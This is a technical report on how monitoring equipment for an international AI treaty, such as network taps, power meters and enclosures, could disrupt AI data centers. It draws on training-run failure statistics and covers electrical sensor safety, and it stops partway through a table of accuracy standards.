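# How Treaty Monitoring Equipment Could Disrupt AI Data Centers

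## What would be installed, and how an AI data center is built

An international agreement on AI might cap the size of the models a country's companies can train, or require safety tests before a model goes into use. Each government would want some way to check that the others were keeping to it. Large models need thousands of specialized chips, and most of those chips sit in large data centers, so proposals for checking tend to start there: meters on the power supply, taps on the network cables, locked enclosures around the machines, seals on the enclosures. Together these make up the treaty equipment. The state and company that run the data center are the host, and the state or international body that relies on the monitoring is the inspecting party. (Technical papers call them the prover and the verifier.)

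The risk that monitoring equipment will disrupt a working data center depends largely on whether the equipment is inline. Power, data or coolant must pass through an inline device, such as a meter wired into a circuit, so its failure can stop the flow. A non-invasive sensor, such as a ring clamped around a cable, measures from outside the wire, fiber or pipe. Nobody has yet run treaty equipment in a commercial AI data center for long enough to count the outages, so the evidence on disruption comes mostly from ordinary data center engineering and older inspection regimes, with a little from prototypes.

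### The proposed equipment

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways of checking compliance, two of which would put separate devices in the building. Network taps would copy the data that AI chips exchange, so that the inspecting party could check it against the work the host declared. Analog sensors such as power meters would give an independent estimate of the chips' total computing, which the declared work would have to match. Tamper-proof server enclosures would protect this setup. The other four ways rely on features inside the chips, on whistleblowers, on staff interviews and on national intelligence.

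*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with low-technology measures, such as inspectors who count chips and cameras that confirm the chips stay in place. It also proposes limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. In its example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. The slow link can carry a chatbot's answers but not the gradients (the corrections to the model that chips must share during training), so the group cannot usefully join a larger training run. The paper also suggests fitting a secure processor next to each chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. One version includes an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. This is probably the most alarming proposal in the literature for a host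 worried about accidents, since a false detection would destroy a chip.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes installing narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in the host's data centers and using a separate data center, checked by both sides, that can run confidential computations. It pessimistically assumes that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss. Small data centers would then need the equipment too, which would mean many more installations.

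The most concrete design is in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The design puts a tap on the link between each pod (a group of racks that the host installs and networks as one unit) and the outside world. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short fingerprints that do not reveal the data behind them. Only the hashes go to the inspecting party, and the host keeps the data. Later the inspecting party picks hashes at random, and the host feeds the matching data into a small isolated cluster in the same building, which reruns the computation to check whether the results agree. Because a cheating host might send information around the tap, the design also includes radio and acoustic sensors, enclosures, jamming devices and filters on the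 power lines.

| Equipment | What it would show or do | Contact with the facility |
|---|---|---|
| Power meter | Electricity used, and so roughly how much computing took place | Non-invasive if clamped around a cable, inline if wired into the circuit |
| Passive tap (unpowered optical splitter) | A copy of the traffic in a fiber | Inline: the light passes through it, though it has no power supply or software to fail |
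| Active tap or gateway | A copy of the traffic; some versions also strip out hidden signals | Inline and powered |
| Bandwidth limiter | Keeps a group of chips from joining a larger training run | Inline and powered |
| Secure processor beside a chip | Snapshots of memory, control of connections | Inline where it controls the connections |
| Power line filter | Blocks hidden signals on power cables | Inline |
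| Enclosure and seals | Signs of tampering | Carries no flow, but surrounds machines that need air, pipes and repairs |
| Cameras, radio and acoustic sensors | Movement of people and chips, suspicious signals | Non-invasive |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight monitoring proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include monitoring devices outside the chip.

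### Power, from the grid to the rack

In a typical layout, the utility delivers electricity at high or medium voltage, and transformers step it down. Switchgear, a set of cabinets holding large breakers and switches, divides the supply and cuts off any section that develops a fault. If the utility supply fails, batteries carry the load until the backup generators start. Distribution units or overhead busbars carry power along the rows, and a smaller unit in each rack distributes it to the servers. Designers often provide two feeds, A and B, for the last stretch, so that a server keeps running if one fails. CUDO Compute's *AI hardware installation & maintenance*, a cloud vendor's guide, advises testing this arrangement under realistic load, because correct wiring does not prove that it works.

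AI servers use a lot of power. The manufacturer Gigabyte lists a server with eight of Nvidia's Rubin chips at about 24 kilowatts, roughly the average use of twenty American homes. For a whole facility, Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips.

A meter could go almost anywhere along this path. One at the utility entrance would measure power for the whole site, including cooling, with only a handful of sensors. Meters at the racks would show which machines were busy, but would require many more devices close to the load. The sensors can be non-invasive in either place, but the power line filter can't be, because the current that feeds the machines has to run through it. Cankaya's system overview recommends such filters as a priority but acknowledges a supply problem, since manufacturers make the high-security grade in small volumes and assemble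 and test it mostly by hand.

### Data, through three networks

Engineers call traffic between a data center and the outside world "north-south" and traffic between machines inside it "east-west." In a reference design from the network equipment manufacturer Cisco, a server with eight AI chips has eight network cards for east-west traffic and two for north-south, which suggests that most of the traffic is east-west.

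*The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) explains that the east-west side usually splits again, into a storage network and a compute network. The storage network brings in training data and model files and saves checkpoints, the copies from which a training run can restart. The compute network carries the intermediate numbers that chips exchange while they work jointly on one model. The north-south network handles user requests, the model's answers and administrators' logins. Because there is no standard layout, and some operators run two of these networks over shared switches, an inspecting party would have to work out the real paths at each site.

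Active taps suit the north-south links because traffic there is modest, small delays matter less, and all of it passes through a few fibers at the edge of the building. But Cankaya also requires that no traffic can get around the taps. This makes sense for security, but network engineers normally want a spare route in case a device fails. If a pod served users through a single inline gateway and that gateway failed, the pod would be unable to respond to anyone, even with its power and cooling intact.

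Passive taps are the more likely choice for the east-west links, where delay and bandwidth are critical, although they divert some of the light in the fiber. They work only on fiber, and connections within a rack, which run up to three to five meters, are often copper. A copper tap has to read the electrical signal and send it on, which Cankaya expects to be costly and complex, with at least a year of lead time before manufacturing.

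How much of this a host would face depends on what the agreement covers. If a pod only runs finished models (inference), the monitored perimeter can be as small as a few hundred accelerators. The heaviest traffic then stays inside the perimeter and crosses no tap, according to Cankaya's system overview. Training is harder to monitor because either the perimeter has to include the whole cluster or taps have to go on the compute and storage networks, which tolerate interference least.

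### Heat, from the chip to the outside air

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans push cool air through the servers, and the building's cooling plant removes the heat. In the newest racks, liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and then to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. The heat exchanger transfers the heat to a second water loop, which carries it to chillers, cooling towers or dry coolers outdoors. The manufacturer ASUS describes its version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as 100% liquid-cooled. Older halls of air-cooled servers will stay in use, so treaty equipment would have to fit both kinds of cooling.

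The main proposals focus on electricity and data, so the equipment most likely to affect cooling is the enclosure. Space is already tight, and taps would add more fiber. A design guide from the chip maker AMD warns that power cables, coolant pipes and fiber all need careful management to leave room for airflow. A heat meter on the coolant pipes could in principle check the power meter's readings. A sensor that clamps to the outside of the pipe would be safer, because one failed manifold connection can destroy hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars within minutes, according to CUDO Compute.

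### Why the proposals favor retrofit

Retrofitting means adding the equipment to a data center that already exists. The alternative is to build monitoring into the chips, the servers or the building from the start. Baker and colleagues judge that features inside the chip would give the fullest view of how it is used. Engineers could also test built-in equipment together with the rack. ASUS, for example, checks power delivery, liquid cooling and network connections on the complete rack, and adding a device later changes the configuration that passed.

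The main argument for external devices over monitors built into chips is time. Cankaya's system overview calls for deployment in weeks or months, using parts with existing supply chains, whereas new AI hardware takes years to arrive. A simple external device is also easier to inspect. No accepted method can prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden flaw, so a rival state would have little reason to trust a monitor inside a chip it did not make. The chips already in service may also be too insecure to monitor themselves, in which case built-in monitoring would require replacing them.

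Retrofitting still has limits. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions of the network tap need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Retrofitting also moves the risk of disruption onto facilities that are already earning money, where every installation means working around running machines.

Cankaya's system overview limits the cost of monitoring equipment to less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The earlier note on taps sets the limit at 5%, with the same ideal. By that note's estimates, the upfront cost of north-south taps would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center, and that of optical east-west taps about 0.2% to 1.5%, so monitoring the internal networks could exceed the 1% ideal. These estimates cover purchase and installation, but not the cost of an outage.

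Cankaya requires that taps not significantly harm the network's latency, bandwidth or reliability, but gives no numerical limit. A host would want one before signing, such as a maximum number of lost hours per year.

One optional technique, the memory wipe, interrupts the machines by design. The inspecting party has the host fill a machine's memory with random data to prove that nothing else remains in it. The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design ran first experiments on Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, because disks write slowly. Leaving out the disks would cut that to an estimated 43 minutes for one compute tray, a single server drawer in the rack.

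### How far development has got

As of late 2026, no AI treaty equipment is in routine service, and no finished system exists that two rival states would both accept. Many of the components, however, are ordinary commercial products. Cankaya points to the German stock exchange, whose Frankfurt network used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its traffic.

Designs have become more specific. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes how taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world could produce the hashes. An April version of the work, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), contains a schematic for a gateway that combines active and passive taps.

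Monitoring hardware is being developed at the scale of racks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot Amodo is building that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of H200s. It also describes work by the startup Lucid Computing to fit instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team (testers who try to defeat the monitoring) controls the test plan and publishes both failures and successes. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Amodo has built a prototype that limits bandwidth at the level of a single tray. The paper's own experiments show that such limits separate training from inference.

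Most of the 17 engineering workstreams that Amodo's approach needs had not started or were not on track when Amodo graded them, according to the documentation of *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for the same idea. The field is very small. About 40 people attended a workshop that Cankaya describes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* as the first of its kind. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

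Estimates of how much longer the monitoring technology will take vary. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 essay on one proposed US-China agreement, gives one to two years, while Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research. Some of the unfinished work is basic from a host's point of view. The open questions in Cankaya's system overview still include how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

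## How one failed part stops a large training run

Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning every accelerator must finish its part of a step before any can begin the next. A cheap device can therefore idle thousands of expensive accelerators if its failure stops just one of them. The best guide to the size of this risk is AI companies' records of how often ordinary training runs stop, why they stop, and how long they take to recover.

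### From a failed part to a restarted run

Typically, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the training data. At the end of a step, the groups combine their gradients so that every copy makes the same correction. This exchange, called a collective operation, needs a contribution from every participant, and the usual software can't drop one partway through. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a paper mostly from Meta, that a normal step takes about 20 seconds on a cluster of about 98,000 GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator).

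Suppose the cable to one accelerator fails. The others reach the end of the step, start the exchange and wait for data that will never arrive. At first the run only appears slow. When a timer runs out, the software stops waiting and the job aborts on every machine. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives about 10 minutes as one common default for this timer. Some faults raise an error straight away, which is better for the host because the job doesn't sit idle until the timer runs out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a software bug that kept failed network cards from raising an error, so the whole job sat idle until the timer ended it.

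A power failure also stops the run, but it tends to take out more machines at once. When a rack loses its power feed, every accelerator in it shuts down, and several power events made Reflection's entire fleet unusable.

Next, the host has to find the faulty part. The machine that reports the timeout may only have detected a fault elsewhere. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two Meta clusters, warns that engineers can easily blame the network when the real cause is a machine stuck loading data. Meta later built a tool that works out which machines are waiting for which others. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 1,500 deliberate failures, and it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A sealed treaty device that such a tool could not query would make the search harder.

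A restart has several stages, some of which take longer on larger clusters. First, the host replaces the faulty machine, which can take up to five minutes if it has to request all its machines again. The accelerators then reconnect to one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. After they load the last checkpoint, the first training step takes several minutes because of one-off setup work. At around 100,000 GPUs, the whole restart took up to 10 minutes.

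Even then, the run may not be back at full speed. In Reflection's case, the median time to the first completed step was 9.7 minutes, but the run needed 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed, so a typical restart took about an hour. Nineteen times, the run crashed again before reaching that speed.

When a failed network part stops a training run, the stop can also disturb the power supply. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on an earlier model, notes that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or start together, the data center's power draw can fall or jump by tens of megawatts.

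A part that slows down can do more harm than one that fails. One slow accelerator or link holds back thousands of others, and without a crash, nothing triggers a restart. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for AI clusters, cites evidence that slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average. A tap that weakened a link without cutting it could cause a similar slowdown.

### The arithmetic of failures and checkpoints

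If parts fail independently, their failure rates add up. With N identical parts, any one of which can stop the run:

mean time between stops = mean time between failures of one part ÷ N

*MCCL* gives an example in which each link between a network card and its switch fails once in five years, or about 43,800 hours. With 100,000 such links, the first failure would come in about 26 minutes.

Real clusters follow the rule fairly well. In the study of Meta's research clusters, jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures. A job on 1,024 GPUs has 128 times as many parts, so the rule predicts a failure every 8.9 hours. The measured average was 7.9 hours.

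Each failure then costs:

time lost per stop = detection + restart + half the checkpoint interval

The last term is there because the run has to repeat everything since its last save, and a failure is equally likely at any point between two saves. Saving more often means less repeated work, but each save may pause the run. If a save takes *w* minutes and the interval is *t*, saving takes up roughly *w*/*t* of the time. Repeated work takes up *t*/(2*M*), where *M* is the mean time between stops. The sum of the two is smallest when they are equal, which gives a rule that engineers usually credit to Young and Daly:

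best interval ≈ √(2 × time to save × mean time between stops)

Suppose a training run stops every 3.1 hours (186 minutes) because of a failure, pauses for five minutes at each save, and needs 10 minutes to detect a failure and restart. The best interval between saves is about 43 minutes. Each failure then wastes about 32 minutes on average, and after the pauses for saving, only about 74% of the time goes to useful training. If each save pauses the run for just 10 seconds and failures are equally frequent, the best interval falls to eight minutes and the useful share rises to about 91%.

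Modern software gets close to the second case by copying the model's state in the background. Wan and colleagues saved a checkpoint at every step with less than 0.9% overhead. This still depends on the network and storage keeping up with the volume of data. One of Reflection's full checkpoints was 7.7 terabytes, and a later stage of training produced checkpoints of 14.5 terabytes every two steps. If taps on the storage network slowed these transfers, the host would have to save less often, and every failure, whatever its cause, would erase more work.

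### How often real runs stop

The best-known record comes from Llama 3, which Meta trained on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs. Over 54 days the run had 466 interruptions. Of these, 47 were planned, and the other 419 were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. The main causes of the unexpected ones were:

| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPUs | 148 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 |
| Software bugs | 54 |
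| Network switches and cables | 35 |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 |
| Network cards | 7 |
| Power supplies | 3 |
| Everything else | 20 |

GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 stops, or 64%. The paper prints a lower share, but its own counts add up to this one. Inline treaty equipment would most resemble the switches, cables, network cards and power supplies, which together caused 45 stops, about one every 29 hours. Despite the stops, Meta spent over 90% of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times.

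Larger clusters have since become more reliable per machine. On a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Llama 3's rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server. The larger job still stopped more often, roughly every 2.6 hours, because it had twice as many GPUs. Network switches and cables caused 5.3% of the interruptions.

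The same paper puts the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. If each recovery takes 10 minutes, only eight of every 18 minutes (44%) are productive. The 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic. The paper calls it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and scaling up the rate from the 32,000-GPU job gives about 50 minutes. But the earlier study of Meta's research clusters projected a failure every 14 minutes at 131,072 GPUs, which works out to about 18 minutes at 100,000. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites a separate estimate of about 30 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Anything from 18 to 50 minutes seems plausible, and failures that frequent would be a serious problem without better ways to recover.

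Smaller runs can also be interrupted often. Reflection trained Beam on 6,144 GPUs and recorded 103 recoveries in 20.2 days, or one every 4.7 hours. Per GPU, that is about 1.75 times as often as in Llama 3's training. A three-month ByteDance run on 9,600 GPUs did much better. Wan and colleagues list 155 failures that their system resolved during the run, or about one every 14 hours.

| Run | GPUs | Mean time between stops | Time spent on useful training |
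|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| ByteDance (Wan and colleagues) | 9,600 | About 14 hours | Up to 97% |
| Meta (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, synchronous recovery (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 100,000 | 18 minutes (estimated) | 44% (calculated) |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 77% |

The last column is only roughly comparable because companies define useful time differently. The useful share also depends heavily on the operator. In the Beam run, it was 73.2% until Reflection relaunched the job with fixes that included better fault detection and a new checkpoint schedule. It was 92.3% for the final fifth of the steps.

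### Training that survives a failure

Even if failures remain just as frequent, a host can lose less computing time by restarting the run faster or by keeping a single failure from stopping the whole run.

Spare machines make restarts faster. Wan and colleagues keep a few machines switched on, checked and ready to join. For a job on 1,024 machines, four spares were enough in 99% of cases, and recovery was up to 11 times faster than sending the whole job back to the queue. Their system also checks the hardware directly instead of waiting for the timer, so it detects a dead network card in 30 seconds rather than about 10 minutes. *PHOENIX* (2026) also keeps recent copies of the model's state in memory and connects a spare without rebuilding the whole job. It restored training in about 40 seconds, although the largest test used 512 GPUs.

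If an agreement allowed only monitored machines to join the run, the host couldn't use a spare without a tap. The monitoring equipment would therefore have to cover the spares too, even though they are idle most of the time.

Elastic training, which Google used for Gemini 2.5, drops the failed group of chips and continues with the rest. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds rather than 10 minutes or more, and that the run continued at about 97% of its normal throughput while the failed group recovered. The chips spent 93.4% of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to adjusting to failures this way, and the other half to rare cases where the elastic method itself failed. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) gives a comparable figure for computing time of 97% for Gemini 1.0, which ran at a smaller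 scale, so the method has not fully made up for the increase in scale.

Meta tested its version on 98,000 GPUs, which it divided into 12 groups. Each group held its own copy of the model. When Salpekar and colleagues killed one group, the others stalled for about three minutes and then continued at full speed per GPU. When the group rejoined, there was another stall of about 100 seconds. The paper puts the total at three minutes, which seems to assume fixes for two problems that added 90 seconds to the test. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute repair, the run would then have eight minutes with all 12 groups and seven with 11:

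(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

That is a big improvement on 44%, but it is calculated from one short experiment. The same calculation gives about 72% if it uses the stalls as measured, without the fixes.

The most radical option is to loosen the synchronization itself. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a Google team divides the accelerators into "learners" that train separately. A central program merges whichever updates have arrived and sends the result back. If a learner fails, the others keep going and it catches up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight learners kept useful work at 88%, compared with 58% for elastic training. With 150,000 chips, the figures were 98% and 88%. The team also trained real models under simulated failures, including one with 5 billion parameters, and found little difference in quality.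 These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because frontier models are far larger.

All of these methods would reduce the harm from treaty equipment, provided that the equipment is divided into the same groups as the machines. If a tap that serves one group fails, the host loses the use of that group for a while. If a single device served several groups, or if one power circuit fed all the taps, one fault could still stop the whole run. A host using elastic training would therefore want the inspecting party's devices divided this way.

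Decoupled DiLoCo needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth between groups of chips that ordinary training does. This makes it less sensitive to a poor link, but it also weakens the proposal to let the inspecting party rule out large training runs by limiting that bandwidth.

### Why inference is easier

A failure disrupts much less work when a data center is serving users with a finished model, because each pod can hold its own copies of the model and answer requests on its own. If one pod fails, the host can send new requests to the others. Users may notice a delay or have to repeat a question, and the service has less capacity until the pod returns, but thousands of other accelerators can keep running.

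In the later stage of Beam's training, inference failures were less disruptive than training failures. The model practiced tasks and learned from scored attempts, and about 80% of the machines ran inference to produce those attempts. When an inference machine failed, the software moved its work to healthy hardware while training continued. One fault took out several racks and about 7% of the attempts in one batch, which Reflection considered acceptable. Only about 16% of failures were on the training side, but each one forced the entire job to restart.

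A single failure can still disrupt inference. A large model can span many machines, so losing one may force the software to restart others running the same model. If several pods share a power feed or a single gateway, a failure there could also take them all offline.

### What 50,000 added devices would do

Suppose a host adds 50,000 inline devices to its training cluster, each device fails once per 10 million hours, and every failure stops the run. By the formula above, the devices would stop the run once every 200 hours on average. Llama 3's training run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every 3.1 hours. The devices would have added six or seven stops over that period, an increase of about 1.5%.

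The host might never notice that. On one of Meta's research clusters, the failure rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 machine-days within a year. But the result depends heavily on the assumed 10 million hours. Ordinary network links offer a more realistic guide. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that about 0.057% of the links between network cards and switches in Alibaba's production network fail each month, or about one failure per 1.3 million hours for each link.

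| Mean time between failures of one device | Mean time between added stops | Added stops in 54 days | Increase over Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | 200 hours | 6.5 | 1.5% |
| 1.3 million hours | 26 hours | 50 | 12% |
| 500,000 hours | 10 hours | 130 | 31% |
| 155,000 hours | 3.1 hours | 418 | 100% |

Even if each device ran for almost 18 years between failures, as in the last row, 50,000 of them would double the number of interruptions.

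The training time lost depends on how long recovery takes. At Alibaba's rate, the host would lose about 1% of its time if each stop set training back 15 minutes, and about 4% if each set it back an hour, as Beam's did. At 10 million hours, the losses would be around 0.1% and 0.5%.

These figures assume that every failure stops the run, which is probably too pessimistic because networks have several routes between switches. When researchers deliberately introduced errors on Meta's network during a 512-GPU test, a feature that steers traffic around bad links kept bandwidth much higher than it was without the feature. The link from a machine to its first switch often has no alternative route, so a failed tap there is more likely to stop the run than one deeper in the network.

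The assumption that devices fail independently errs in the other direction. Thousands of identical devices could share a manufacturing defect or a firmware bug and fail within the same week. Ordinary parts already cause similar problems. In late 2023, a driver bug became the main cause of failed jobs on one of Meta's clusters. Monitoring tools can also cause trouble without breaking. Wan and colleagues traced one slowdown to a diagnostic program that had accidentally changed the GPUs' speed settings. False alarms also led their system to remove healthy machines from service.

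The figure of 50,000 would be reasonable if the agreement required taps on most of the internal fiber. Cisco's *The Critical Role of High-Quality Optics in AI Networks* (2025) reports over 4,000 optical transceivers (the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back) per 1,000 GPUs. A cluster the size of Llama 3's would therefore have about 65,000 transceivers and around 33,000 links, each carrying traffic in both directions. Cankaya expects the inspecting party to sample this internal traffic rather than capture all of it. Sampling would reduce the number of monitors, but any splitter that stays in the fiber still counts toward N.

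Monitoring the edge of the building would take far fewer taps. With 500 devices and Alibaba's failure rate, one would fail about every 108 days. A training run might continue through the failure if its data were already inside the building.

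## Clamp-on current sensors and inline power meters

Only inline power meters add another part whose failure can stop a training run, because the current flows through them. Most power sensors instead clamp around a conductor and measure its magnetic field. These still carry some risk, because the meter also needs a wired voltage connection, and one common type of sensor can produce a lethal voltage if a technician unplugs it the wrong way.

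The evidence on these devices comes from laboratory tests, manufacturers' specifications and standard circuit calculations, not from treaty equipment in service.

### Why a clamp is not enough

Power is voltage times current. In an alternating-current circuit both rise and fall 50 or 60 times a second, so a meter multiplies them thousands of times a second and takes the average. For smooth waves, the power in each phase is:

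P = V × I × cos φ

Here φ is the angle by which the current lags the voltage, and cos φ is the power factor. Large buildings use three phases, so the meter adds three such products. For direct current, the formula is V × I.

A clamp measures only current (I). US utilities normally let voltage vary by up to 5% either way, so if the inspecting party assumes the nominal voltage, its power reading could be off by 5 megawatts at a 100-megawatt site. The party would also lack the phase angle between voltage and current (φ), which it needs to calculate real power. An accurate power meter therefore needs a wire to each phase to measure voltage.

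These wires carry only a few thousandths of an ampere, but they connect to copper bars that can deliver tens of thousands of amperes into a short circuit. Each wire needs a fuse close to where it leaves the bar. If the wire's insulation later fails, the fuse blows and the host's power stays on. Without a fuse, the thin wire could burn or start an arc inside the switchgear.

A blown fuse can also lead to a false accusation. If it disconnects one of the meter's three voltage wires, the meter reports about a third less power although the load has not changed. Anyone reading only the total might conclude that the host had switched off a third of its machines or moved them to another supply. Recording the voltage of each phase alongside the total would quickly show whether a wire had gone dead.

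A clamp-on meter is mostly non-invasive, but its voltage wires have to be connected to the panel. If the panel has a spare breaker or metering terminals, an electrician may be able to connect them without an outage. Otherwise the host has to shut down the panel or let the electrician work on it live. Some sensors measure voltage through a cable's insulation, but they are less accurate than a wired connection and don't work through a metal shield.

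### Current transformers and Rogowski coils

A current transformer is an iron ring wound with many turns of fine wire. The main conductor passes through the hole. *Beyond the Knee Point* (Hargrave, Thompson and Heilman, 2017) explains that the alternating current in the conductor creates an alternating magnetic field in the iron, which drives a smaller current through the winding. This current creates an opposing field, so almost no net magnetism remains in the ring. A transformer marked 2000:5 produces 5 amperes in the winding when the conductor carries 2,000.

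The ring has almost no effect on the circuit it measures. In the tests described below, a 2000:5 transformer at full load had a peak of about 20 volts across its winding. The winding has 400 turns, so the peak voltage drop in the main conductor was about 0.05 volts.

Solid-core transformers are closed rings, so an electrician has to disconnect the conductor and thread it through. Split-core transformers open to fit around the conductor. Accuenergy's *Split-Core Current Transformers*, a manufacturer's catalogue, lists revenue-grade models for up to 5,000 amperes that can be installed without disconnecting the conductor. The joints in a split ring leave small air gaps, which weaken the magnetic path and make high accuracy harder to achieve.

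A Rogowski coil is a flexible loop of wire with no iron in it. Its output depends on how quickly the current changes:

u = −M × di/dt

M is a constant set by the coil's shape and number of turns. Because the output is proportional to the current's rate of change, a circuit called an integrator has to convert it back into a measure of current. The coil can't saturate and wraps easily around large or awkwardly shaped busbars, but its signal is weak. Several coils tested in *Comparative Analysis of Additional Measurement Error Introduced by Inductive Current Transformers* (Kaczmarek, Ozimek and Cal, 2026) produce only 100 millivolts per 1,000 amperes. The integrator can also limit accuracy. Earlier work by Kaczmarek found errors below 1% for a coil alone, but above 5% at higher frequencies for a coil combined with one commercial signal conditioner.

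### The danger of an open secondary

If someone disconnects a current transformer's secondary winding while the main conductor is carrying current, nothing opposes the magnetic field in the ring, so the voltage at the winding's loose ends jumps. This could kill anyone who touches the wires, but the host's machines keep running.

Subudhi, Joshi and colleagues (2017), in *Open Secondary Testing of Window-Type Current Transformers*, measured the voltage across an open secondary for the US nuclear regulator, which wanted to know whether it could start a fire. They looped a cable carrying up to about 400 amperes ten times through each transformer, to imitate a single conductor carrying about 4,000. When they opened the secondary, the voltage peaked at 3,612 volts on a 2000:5 transformer and 6,138 volts on a 4000:5 one. Waiting for a period of low load would not make the job safe, because the larger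 transformer still produced 2,346 volts with the equivalent of only 60 amperes in the conductor.

None of the 63 tests started a fire, and the current in the main cable did not change when the secondary opened. In some tests, the secondary stayed open for as long as 10 minutes without significant heating. The study covered only two transformers from one manufacturer, with secondary cable whose insulation could withstand 10,000 volts, so it doesn't rule out a fire in older or damaged wiring. For a host, though, the result suggests that an open secondary mainly endangers people.

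The standard precaution is to bridge the secondary before working on it. California Department of Industrial Relations' *Current Transformer Secondaries* requires employers to do this if they cannot switch off the main conductor first. A better choice for treaty equipment is a sensor with a resistor built into the ring, which keeps the secondary circuit closed even when the lead is unplugged. These sensors put out a third of a volt at full current. MicroDAQ's *Accu-CT Revenue Grade Split Core Current Transformer*, a reseller's listing, describes a $77 model that needs no shorting blocks and that a gloved electrician can open with one hand. Accuenergy gives its low-voltage clamps a slightly weaker accuracy rating than its 5-ampere ones, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

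Treaty meters should have their own sensors and not be wired into the current transformers that feed the host's protective relays. Hargrave and colleagues explain that a current transformer saturates when the current is too large for the load on its secondary, and a meter adds to that load. A saturated transformer gives the relay a false reading just when the relay may need to trip a breaker.

### Inline meters and hot joints

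The simplest inline sensor is a shunt, a metal bar of known resistance that an electrician bolts into the circuit. The voltage across the bar, divided by its resistance, gives the current. A common type for 1,000 amperes drops 50 millivolts at full load, so its resistance is 50 micro-ohms. The heat it produces is:

P = I² × R = 1,000² × 0.00005 = 50 watts

Fifty watts is about the output of a soldering iron, and a shunt's maker designs the bar to shed that heat. A poor bolted joint with the same resistance produces the same heat in a smaller space. If the joint loosens until its resistance is ten times higher, it gives off 500 watts, enough to damage insulation and eventually break the circuit or start a fire.

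An inline device needs at least two joints in every conductor it interrupts, or at least six in a three-phase circuit, so a hundred such devices would add at least 600 joints. Electricians normally use an infrared camera to look for hot joints, so any sealed cover over a treaty device should have a window that lets infrared through.

Some socket meters, the plug-in type on the outside of many American houses, also carry the full current. They are typically limited to 200 amperes. On a 415-volt three-phase supply, that is about 144 kilowatts, or roughly one rack of 72 accelerators at 1.8 kilowatts each. Socket meters for larger loads measure through current transformers and carry none of the load current. Most panel meters, which are mounted in switchgear doors, work the same way, so they are usually as harmless as a clamp except during installation.

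When the electronics in a direct-connected meter fail, the host normally keeps its power, because the current runs through solid metal. Removing the meter cuts the supply unless the socket has a bypass. Many household smart meters contain a switch that lets the utility disconnect a customer remotely. A treaty meter should not have this switch, because a software fault could open it and cut the power.

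### What the accuracy classes cover

The international standards body IEC sets accuracy classes for current transformers, while its American counterpart, ANSI, publishes them for complete meters. A transformer and a meter that are each rated "0.2" can together be off by more than 0.2%.

| Standard | Covers | Main classes | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61869-2 | Current transformers | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | Full accuracy at 100–120% of rated current |
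| IEC 61869-2, "S" classes | Current transformers | 0.2S, 0.5S | Full accuracy at 20–120%, looser limits down to 1% |
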